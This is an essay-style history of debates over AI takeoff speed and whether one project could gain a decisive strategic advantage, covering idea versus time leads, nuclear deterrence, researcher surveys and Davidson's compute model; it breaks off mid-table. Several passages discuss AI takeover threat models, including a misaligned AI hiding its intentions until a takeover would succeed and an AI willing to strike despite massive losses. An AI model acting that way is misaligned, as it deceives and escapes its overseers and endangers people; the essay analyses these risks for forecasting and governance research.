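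Secrets can leak, but Kokotajlo expected spying to become only a little more effective during takeoff, because spies would still have to work their way into organizations run by people. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but guarding a whole economy for decades is much harder than guarding one company for three years. He also did not expect investors to want their money back 10 to 100 times sooner. DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company was still covering losses of about $1 billion a year.

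In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, with money from large investors or a government. They keep using public research but publish none of their own. The leader starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. He used 30 years as the standard for a decisive lead, so a six-month lead meets it only if progress is at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

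The weaker projects might also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than forming a trade bloc, because AI research depended more on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also argued that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. This is true by his definition, but a coalition of many companies or countries would have to satisfy more people than a single company does, which was much of what critics of a decisive project wanted. Kokotajlo, however, expected only a few people to control even a broad coalition.

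### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of discoveries the leader has and a rival lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the rival needs to catch up. His model showed that the idea lead would grow, and from this he had wrongly concluded that a three-year lead would last.

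Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its closest rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If takeoff then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to find the same 90. That is as much progress as three years brought before takeoff, so the lead has not grown. Kokotajlo's argument required a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old speed, or 900 ideas.

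The leading project can still gain a decisive lead if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. Its rival then follows the same path three years later, and at 300 ideas a year, that gap amounts to 900 ideas. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows even though the time gap stays the same.

He then considered a leader that makes only 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. Each year the leader might gain 270 public ideas and find 30 of its own, while the rival gains the same 270 and finds 27 of its own. After three years the leader is 99 ideas ahead instead of 90, but the rival could now gain that many in four months.

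The results depend mainly on how much of the progress the leader makes itself and keeps secret. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which one company makes 30 percent of all discoveries and everyone else publishes.

| Three years into a takeoff at ten times the old speed | Lead in ideas | Time the rival needs to catch up | Worth in years at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project keeps everything secret | 900 | 3 years | 30 |
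| Leader makes 10 percent itself, rival nearly as much | 99 | 4 months | 3.3 |
| Leader makes 30 percent itself, everyone else publishes | 360 | 1.7 years | 12 |

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader contributes only a small part of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. Christiano had said something similar about airplanes. The correction also makes the size of a lead depend on the kind of takeoff. The more widely AI research is spread, the more the leader relies on public progress, and the faster its lead shrinks when measured in years.

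Kokotajlo still thought that a company making 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The example supports this only if progress becomes fast enough. At ten times the old speed, the company adds 90 secret ideas a year to its original 90, so it needs nine years to build a lead of 900 ideas. At a hundred times the old speed, it adds 900 a year and needs less than 11 months. Both times are correct only if nobody else discovers the same ideas, but rivals working on similar systems often would.

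A reader of the review asked whether the ability to win depends on the idea lead instead of the clock-time lead. Kokotajlo thought it might and said he would like to see data. If it does, the leader in the second case has roughly the same advantage over its rival as before takeoff, but it has four months to use it instead of three years. Building weapons, persuading allies or planning a pivotal act might easily take longer than four months.

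Another reader argued that theft and leaks depend on social processes, which may not speed up as much as research. If rivals always steal the leader's secrets after one year, and research runs ten times faster, the leader holds ten times as many secrets as before. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely in a slow takeoff than it had been in earlier periods of history.

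The same discussion distinguished a broad advantage, spread across many abilities, from a tall one in a single important ability. Sotala had made a similar point in 2016, using biological weapons as an example. A neglected field may still contain many easy discoveries, so the first project to take it seriously can advance quickly there while remaining only slightly ahead overall. The calculation with ideas leaves this out because it counts every idea equally.

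### Countries, companies and economies of scale

Christiano had agreed with part of the original argument. According to Kokotajlo's review, he thought it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

Size explains much of the difference. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, a company that spends $1 billion a year accounts for one part in 100,000. Its share would have to double almost 16 times to reach half of the total, whereas a country with a quarter of the world's output needs a single doubling. A country can also fund a secret project by taxing the rest of its economy, so the project doesn't have to sell its discoveries to raise money.

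Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over its government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology and perhaps some "skullduggery", rather than going to war with the United States. He usually assumed that AI systems had taken over the company first. The company would need a large advantage over politicians and officials in persuasion and planning, but not a stronger army. Its opponents could have AI advisers too, so the outcome would depend on whether their advisers were of similar quality and whether they listened to them.

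In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) gave a different reason to expect power to concentrate in a gradual takeoff. Large companies can already spread fixed costs over more sales, and their products may become more useful as more people adopt them. When two monopolies merge, they can also stop overcharging each other. But the difficulty of getting people with different interests to work together limits companies' growth. A group of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might mislead or misunderstand each other, while a group of 1,000 contains almost 500,000. Managers have to monitor employees, and employees spend time protecting their own positions.

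If copies of one AGI did all of a company's work and tried to do what its chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear. Companies could then grow far larger, and Dai saw no reason why the most efficient economy would not be one run entirely by copies of a single AGI. A government might notice this, nationalize its productive resources and put them under one AGI that obeyed a supreme leader or a small group. Other countries would have to do the same, find some other advantage or fall behind.

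In Kokotajlo's model, such a country would make a large share of the world's progress and could keep all of its own work secret. That is much closer to the case in which a three-year lead lasts. But other governments could reorganize in the same way, so economies of scale might produce two or three enormous rivals instead of one winner. The argument also holds only if the AGI reliably obeys its owner. An error in its goals would affect every factory and ministry at once, and no independent company or official would be left to notice it.

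### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949 (dates from Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*). In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano suggested that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be a decisive strategic advantage, though a two-year lead probably would not. He thought no other technology would have been decisive with so short a lead.

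Some people at the time wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann expected a war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union and argued for attacking before it had the bomb. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay thought the United States could have stopped the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons but chose not to.

American officers who studied the question in secret were less confident. In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues) estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet target areas, assuming that every bomb would reach its target. The attack might kill as many as 2.7 million people and would temporarily reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, with oil refineries hit especially hard. But it would not by itself make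 the Soviet Union surrender. It would strengthen most Soviet citizens' will to fight, and Soviet forces could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East before shortages slowed them.

The assumption about delivery was also optimistic. Commenters on Christiano's essay pointed out that the bombers were slow compared with the new jet fighters, and that the Soviet nuclear programme was working at secret sites. One commenter put the 1948 arsenal below 100 bombs, and another put it at barely a dozen, most of them unusable because of poor maintenance. A few bombs could have destroyed a few cities, but controlling a hostile country would have required far more.

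The enormous jump in explosive power that AI Impacts measured did not give the United States control of the world, because it lacked enough bombs, reliable aircraft and knowledge of where to attack. The same lesson could apply to AI, but as a commenter on the essay noted, mass-producing bombs took years, while anyone with the software and enough computers can copy an AI system almost at once. Fast copying would help the leader turn a discovery into power more quickly, and it would also help a rival that stole the software.

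American leaders didn't know how long their lead would last, either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, their experts had predicted that the Soviet Union would get a bomb in 1952 at the earliest, and probably later. When air samples showed otherwise, the secretary of defence for a while preferred to believe that a laboratory had exploded by accident. An AI project that plans to use part of its lead for safety work, as MIRI recommended, could likewise overestimate its lead over a rival that works in secret.

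The American advantage outlasted the monopoly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a lead in numbers and capability that continued through the 1950s and mostly disappeared in the early 1960s. The United States built a much larger arsenal to preserve that lead. A country can therefore stay well ahead for years after a rival acquires the basic technology. But the American lead became less useful as the Soviet arsenal grew, because the United States could no longer expect to win a war without suffering terrible damage.

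### Whether nuclear weapons limit an AI lead

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if this capability survives the arrival of AGI, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. The winner could still become far more powerful. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country's vital interests are at stake, so a country with much better AI might win wars fought through smaller allies, or expand into areas such as the South China Sea. But it couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. This would rule out most decisive projects in Bostrom's sense, because complete world domination includes nuclear-armed countries.

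To escape this limit, an attacker would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered each method in an interview that the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours published in March 2026. They thought AI would help with all three but probably not enough.

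Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar and background noise masks the sound of their engines. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine sounds underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them. But the defender can build decoys, cover roads with netting and drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

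Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may order their commanders to strike if the commanders judge that an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation after its leaders were dead. Missile defence is also expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

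An attacker would also have to trust a plan that it could never test in full. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on game theory, shows how much confidence it would need. Let *p* be the chance of destroying the whole arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if this fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

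(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

If the damage is 1,000 and the attempt costs 1, an attack with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than about 112. At 99 percent, the threshold falls to about 11. Better AI could therefore make an attack much more tempting without making it certain to succeed, especially for leaders who believed that the prize was permanent control of the world. The paper then assumes that AGI would give its owner absolute dominance and leave the loser no way to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib dispute that assumption, so the model can't show whether they are right.

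Nuclear strategists also disagree about how complete the attack would have to be. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that policy is right, a lead in AI could have some coercive value long before it made a perfect strike possible.

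Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposite case, mainly on grounds of cost. Watching every ocean and intercepting every surviving missile has been too expensive for an attacker. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country with missiles can always add more. Pimpale expects that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI, while its rival's costs stay the same. The leader could then fill space with radar satellites and interceptors and send underwater drones after its rival's submarines.

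In his example of a reversal, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. Even a tenfold reduction, which would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, may be hard to achieve. At two launch companies he examined, research and administration accounted for about half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, unless production and components also became much cheaper. Pimpale thinks they would. A device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because makers spread design and testing costs over so few units. The interceptors would also have to stop only the missiles that survived the first strike.

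The two sides reach different conclusions, but both make the outcome depend on whether the defender can adapt in time. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. But the attacker has to build things too. Thousands of satellites and drones would take years to produce, and rivals would see many of them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy worry more about a sudden improvement in analysing existing intelligence, which could happen inside a data centre without a rival noticing.

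Such an improvement could come before AGI. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Drexler, who thought it extremely implausible that humanity would face high-level AI before some capable group had AI that was potentially decisive in their hands. A gradual takeoff could therefore include short periods in which one country has a dangerous advantage over another, even if general AI capability never jumps.

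A rival that sees such a period coming may act before it begins, so a decisive project could cause a nuclear war even if its AI would never have been able to win one. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but a stronger reason if a small lead would soon become decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty. They could also adopt dangerous precautions, such as letting more officers launch missiles or installing systems that retaliate automatically.

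*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mostly buy a country time to develop better defences, which helps only if the country has advanced AI of its own. It predicts that China could keep its deterrent against the United States. Russia has far more warheads than China but little ability to compete in AI, so it might keep its missiles while its economy and other forces became obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. If this is right, the leading project might come to dominate most countries but not its closest rival.

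But economic superiority doesn't translate easily into control over a nuclear-armed state. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. Technological superiority hasn't always been enough even against opponents without nuclear weapons, as the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan showed. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union, because American leaders did not want another war or expect the public to accept a surprise nuclear attack.

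These restraints on people might not apply to a misaligned AI. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI could accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the surviving copies could rebuild and no enemies remained. The author agreed that an agent that cares mainly about the distant future and can easily replace its losses would be willing to strike with a much smaller lead. A democratic government would want to be almost certain that no missile could reach its cities, whereas the AI would need enough power stations, chip factories and robots to survive the retaliation. Until it had them, a nuclear war could destroy it too.

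## How far opinion had moved by 2021, and why

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project might gain a decisive lead even if takeoff was gradual. Ten years earlier, gradual takeoff would have been the claim that needed defending. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) examined how much of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in capability.

He found three main parts to the argument: AI is dangerous because alignment may fail, its capabilities will jump, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. The predicted jump explained how a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage and why people could not solve alignment by trial and error. It also made a "treacherous turn" more plausible, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

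Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability, but they still expected humanity to lose control of the future to misaligned AI. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values, none of which requires a jump or a failure of alignment. In a gradual takeoff, the leading AI systems can stay too close in capability for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. They can still all far surpass people, which is the condition Christiano's scenarios depend on.

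Adamczewski slightly overstated how much the older claims depend on a jump. Sotala had already described a decisive advantage without one, and Yudkowsky's example of an AI that waits until it can hide everything works even if its abilities grow smoothly. But Adamczewski was right that most of the published case for a single winner assumed a jump.

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, had been struck by the same variety at a conference that January. He counted at least six distinct arguments, any of which a person could believe without the others. He thought it a warning sign when a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, because its members may be looking for ways to go on believing it. But someone who worried about nuclear weapons before they existed could have had equally mixed reasons, fearing deliberate use, accidents, political instability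 or a chain reaction much larger than anyone intended, and still have been right to worry.

This defence works for the general claim that AI is dangerous, but not for the plan for a decisive project, which was meant to address one particular danger. Somebody who mainly fears that AI will start a war between great powers has little reason to want one project to get far ahead of the rest.

### Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments

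Ben Garfinkel, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older arguments more closely than almost anyone else had. 80,000 Hours published an interview with him in July 2020, about a year after recording it. In the interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he objects that much of the case rests on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on simple thought experiments.

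Many of those thought experiments feature what Garfinkel called a "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else in the world. He thought AI might instead take over a few more tasks every year, while individual systems gradually became more general, planned further ahead and needed less supervision. The first system able to do everything a person can do would then already be much better than people at most of it, and many other very capable systems would already exist. The arrival of "human-level" AI would therefore not be an obvious moment for one project to seize control.

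He also criticized the argument that the AI we build will probably seek power because most possible goals would lead an AI to do so. An airplane with 100 windows, each open or closed, has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, and only one has every window closed. Airplanes still fly with their windows closed, because engineers choose designs instead of drawing them at random. The example is a good answer to an argument that only counts possibilities, but it is less reassuring about AI, because engineers can see an open window but have no reliable way to inspect a model's goals.

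Another classic worry was that human preferences are too complicated to write down. Garfinkel pointed out that developers had trained systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters without being able to specify those skills precisely, so perhaps AI could learn preferences in the same way. But an AI can understand what people want without trying to bring it about. Ngo listed this as a separate problem, noting that even if we knew exactly what we wanted, we would not know how to build an agent that tried to do it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans ended up wanting many other things.

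Garfinkel thought smoother progress would help mainly by giving people time to prepare. He compared it to climate change. Governments have handled climate change badly, but they are much better off seeing it in advance than discovering it suddenly.

The newer arguments did not satisfy him either. Many of them rested on a couple of recent blog posts, and he would not have wanted millions of dollars and many people's careers to depend on those alone. He still considered AI safety and governance among the best things to work on, partly because so few people did. He had changed his mind mostly by losing confidence in the older arguments, without gaining much in the newer ones.

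### How large was the change?

After the interview came out, Garfinkel took questions online in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He said he was "pretty confident" that, over the previous three years, people concerned with the long-term future had on average come to give less credence to discontinuous progress and to AGI arriving very soon, and that their concerns about AI had become more varied. He remembered people wondering whether to start a doctorate in machine learning, because AGI might arrive before they finished, though he warned that this memory might be exaggerated.

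The researcher Max Daniel, by contrast, had not found rapid takeoff or a sudden emergence of AGI to be particularly common views at a meeting on AI strategy in late 2017 or early 2018. Most people Daniel knew who had thought seriously about such questions in 2017 held roughly the same views three years later. Rohin Shah, whose experience was closer to Garfinkel's, suggested that part of the disagreement might be a difference between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe.

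On a more modest description of the change, researchers had lost confidence in a sudden start to the intelligence explosion but kept most of the theory. Christiano still expected runaway progress once AI surpassed people at AI research, and disagreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly about what would come before. In 2026, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* still urged heads of government to prepare for one.

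That account describes the theory fairly but understates what the change meant for strategy. Two people who agree completely about superintelligence can still disagree about whether a decisive project is possible, because they have different expectations about what technology its rivals will have by the time superintelligence arrives.

### A survey of AI safety researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is a better guide to opinion at the time than memories of what "people" believed, which are weak evidence. In August 2020 the survey went to 135 researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and AI Impacts, and 75 of them (56 percent) replied.

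Clarke and his colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the chance that it had happened in each of several ways. One was the scenario people remembered from Bostrom's book, in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of world domination. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one about easily measured goals and the other about systems that seek influence. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that would not have happened without AI. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

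The median estimates for the five named scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 percent, and "other scenarios" received 20 percent. Takeover by a single AI, once the standard picture of the danger, had become one possibility among several, with the middle half of answers running from 5 to 20 percent. But there was no new consensus. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70 percent or more, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

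The most direct evidence of a turn is that 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since their first year in the field. This counts against Daniel's impression that few people had changed their minds, but it relies on respondents' memories of their earlier views and doesn't show how much their estimates fell.

It also doesn't show that respondents had stopped believing in a fast takeoff. As Clarke and colleagues cautioned, they might have come to think that another catastrophe would happen first. Suppose a researcher once gave a single AI a 20 percent chance of taking over and considered no other disaster. If she later decides there is a 25 percent chance that a war or some other AI catastrophe comes first, her estimate for the single AI falls to 15 percent, even though she expects the same kind of takeoff as before.

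Worries about AI systems taking control had not disappeared either. The median respondent gave the single-AI scenario and Christiano's two stories a combined 50 percent. Discussing the same survey in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander reported that the median chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind was about 10 percent. Multiplying that by the typical estimate for the single-AI scenario gives roughly 1 percent. A product of medians is only a rough guide, since it need not match anyone's actual opinion, but it suggests that the typical respondent thought the scenario very unlikely.

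### What machine-learning researchers thought

Most AI researchers had never adopted the older case, so their opinions are a useful comparison. In 2016 and again in 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied to the 2022 survey. Some of the 2022 respondents considered an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct.

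A four-year takeoff would fit that description, so someone could accept the argument and still agree with Christiano about almost everything. Another answer suggests that respondents did not expect a takeoff of days. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level, which leaves a 40 percent chance that 30 years would not be enough.

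AI Impacts widened the survey in 2023 from two publication venues to six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports replies from 2,778 researchers to nearly the same questions. Grace later wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2023. The arguments that divided AI safety researchers in those years apparently did little to change how worried the wider profession was. AI Impacts ran a fourth edition in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025.

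### Why MIRI did not move

MIRI's leading researchers kept most of the older view. They thought AGI was more likely to depend on new insights than on steady improvement of existing systems, and Yudkowsky was still arguing against Christiano in 2021 that takeoff would be sudden. But they also had an argument that did not depend on a sudden takeoff.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later described the central difficulty of alignment as crossing "the gap between before and after", meaning before and after an AI can take over. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objected that this assumed a sharp threshold, and argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one attempt. A reply in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* places the threshold in the AI's situation instead of its abilities, because an AI that has long been scheming may act only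 once it can succeed.

How abruptly behaviour changes depends on how long AI systems wait before attempting a takeover. Suppose the chance of success starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points with each generation. A model that tries at 10 percent will fail nine times out of ten and give people a clear warning. If every model waits until the chance reaches 90 percent, people will see nine generations of good behaviour first. But a model that expects its developers to replace it with one with different goals would have less reason to wait, so some early attempts seem likely.

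Large steps between model generations would make such warnings rarer. A reader of *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on this disagreement, pointed out that progress is never literally continuous, because developers release distinct models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The two sides therefore disagree about how big the steps are. If one new model raised the chance of a successful takeover from 5 to 60 percent, even an impatient AI might give no usable warning.

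### Did the arguments cause the turn?

Garfinkel thought Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*, published in February 2018, had been "pretty influential", but opinion seems to have started moving before then. Daniel had heard people say in the summer of 2017, including staff at important organizations, that something else had already replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model of AI risk. In a field this small, publication dates are a poor guide to when an argument began to have an effect. Christiano had objected to Bostrom's view of decisive advantages in 2014, and Drexler had been circulating parts of his report since December 2016. The essay may have clearly expressed views that people had already come to through conversation.

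It is harder to explain why the arguments persuaded people when they did. Garfinkel saw no reason why someone couldn't have written Christiano's essay in the mid-2000s, and Hanson had made similar points in 2008. Readers may have been more receptive to Christiano because he worked on alignment and thought the danger was real, while Hanson doubted much of the case for worrying about AI. They could accept Christiano's view of takeoff without giving up their concern about AI.

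The success of deep learning is at most a partial alternative explanation. People could watch systems improve as developers added data and computing power, which made a lone programmer's sudden insight harder to imagine. But as Garfinkel noted, machine learning had already largely overtaken older approaches to AI when Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, and opinion changed several years later. Yudkowsky also counted AlphaGo, one of deep learning's greatest successes, as support for sudden jumps.

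Newcomers could also have shifted average opinion without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field has 20 researchers, 16 of whom expect a sudden takeoff. If 60 newcomers arrive and only 12 of them expect one, the share falls from 80 to 35 percent. Daniel thought this had happened as younger researchers joined who knew machine learning and tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. Shah corrected part of this account, saying that he, Christiano and Adam Gleave had not come from machine learning. He suspected that they had all chosen to work on it because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach.

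The growth of policy work brought in people with different concerns. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, respondents who worked on government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse than technical researchers. Alexander put the figures at very roughly 15 percent and 10 percent. People who study relations between states naturally think about several powers having advanced AI, whatever they believe about takeoff.

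Some of the apparent change may also have come from people discovering what others had thought all along. Daniel recalled that around 2016, people sometimes spent a long time interpreting brief, secondhand remarks from a supposed authority. There was once a rumour that "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, but it was unclear who they were or how soon they meant. Asya Bergal pointed out that others often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent researchers were. When those researchers began to publish their doubts, the views expressed publicly in the field could change faster than anyone's private views.

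Open argument did not resolve the deepest disagreements. Daniel described sharing an office for months with people whose views seemed badly wrong, without ever discussing those views. Others spent dozens of hours on structured conversations meant to help the two sides understand each other, but Daniel thought these mostly failed. The arguments of 2018 to 2020 probably did more to persuade newcomers and people who were unsure than to change firm opinions. But the 69 percent in Clarke and colleagues' survey is too large a share for newcomers alone to explain, because the survey measured how individuals' views had changed.

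### Unlikely or undesirable?

Most of this change concerned whether a decisive project was likely. Clarke and colleagues asked about a hostile AI taking over the world, but not whether a careful project should try to prevent this by developing AI that powerful first. A researcher could lower her estimate of the danger and still want such a project, or keep her estimate and oppose it.

For someone who judges the plan by its results, its chance of success matters a great deal. Suppose a careful project that gained a decisive lead would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, but attempting it would add 2 points by provoking rivals, whether or not it succeeded. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. Someone who lowers her estimate of that chance from 30 to 5 percent should abandon the plan, even if she would still be glad to see it work.

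Takeoff speed also affected how much a small group could hope to achieve. In the interview, Garfinkel had argued that nobody living long before the agricultural or industrial revolution could have done much to influence how it turned out, and that the same might be true of AI. A reader replied that this depends on takeoff, because if the first AGI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world, whoever shaped it will have had an enormous influence on the future. Belief in fast takeoff therefore made a decisive project seem feasible and the work of a few researchers seem exceptionally important. Ngo thought that people could still influence a more gradual transition, because even that would be faster than the Industrial Revolution and would concentrate power more.

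Other objections, such as Hanson's warning about an act of war and Drexler's doubts about defining human values, do not depend on the odds. Ngo listed another that he called the "human safety problem," which the researcher Wei Dai had recently emphasized. Giving any human absolute power might not produce a good long-term future, even if that person is very altruistic and the AI obeys perfectly. Power corrupts people, and nobody knows how a person's values would change over a billion years. A committee would reduce the danger of one eccentric ruler, but Ngo doubted that any known institution would remain reliable for thousands of years.

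A return to faster forecasts would weaken the objection that a decisive project is unlikely, but not these other objections. In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano responded by calling for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

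## 2022–2026: faster takeoff models and measured leads between developers

Christiano's forecast of November 2026 was far more urgent than anything in *Takeoff speeds*, but it is compatible with the same theory, because a smooth change can be over within a few years or even a few months. From 2023 onward, several researchers tried to calculate how long a gradual takeoff would last, and their answers were short enough to make the word "gradual" much less reassuring. By late 2026, published test results also made it possible to check another assumption of the turn, that the leading developers would stay close together.

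### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in January 2023. He timed takeoff by what AI could do instead of by economic growth. Takeoff would begin when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and end when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" meant that a company could automate the task profitably with less than a year of work.

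In Davidson's model, AI's abilities depend on effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. That increase would take just under six years if effective compute grew fivefold every year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold. Davidson thought the rate would probably be above fivefold and could reach a hundredfold.

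Davidson expected such high rates because of two feedback loops. Impressive systems attract investors, who pay for larger training runs and more research. AI also does part of the research itself. He guessed that by the time AI could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it would be doing 20 to 40 percent of those in AI research, making research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The boost would grow as AI took over more of the work. In his simulations, AI's contribution shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

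Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten repeats a calculation from Davidson's work to show why. It starts with 20,000 human researchers who double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 years of labour. By the time AGI exists, they have found the easy improvements, and a doubling takes perhaps 100 times as much labour, or 4 million years. But training an AI takes far more computation than running one, so a developer that can train an AGI can also run about 100 million copies of it. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish a doubling in about two weeks, though Davidson's rough estimate was a month.

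The copies might spend most of that time waiting for experiments or new chips. To represent such delays, Davidson used a standard formula from economics. In a simple version, research needs two equally important kinds of work: an amount *A* that AI does and an amount *B* that it can't speed up. Output is then

(½*A*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*B*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

where ρ describes how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. Davidson used −0.5, a figure from comparable parts of the economy. With that value, a thousandfold increase in *A* raises output by a factor of 3.8, and no increase can raise it more than fourfold. As ρ approaches zero, the same thousandfold increase raises output about 32-fold. The ceiling rises only when AI takes over some of the remaining work, as it gradually does during Davidson's takeoff.

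Davidson warned that his probabilities were not robust. They assume that somebody builds AGI by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | Best estimate | If AGI needs 100,000 times less training compute | Counting only tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
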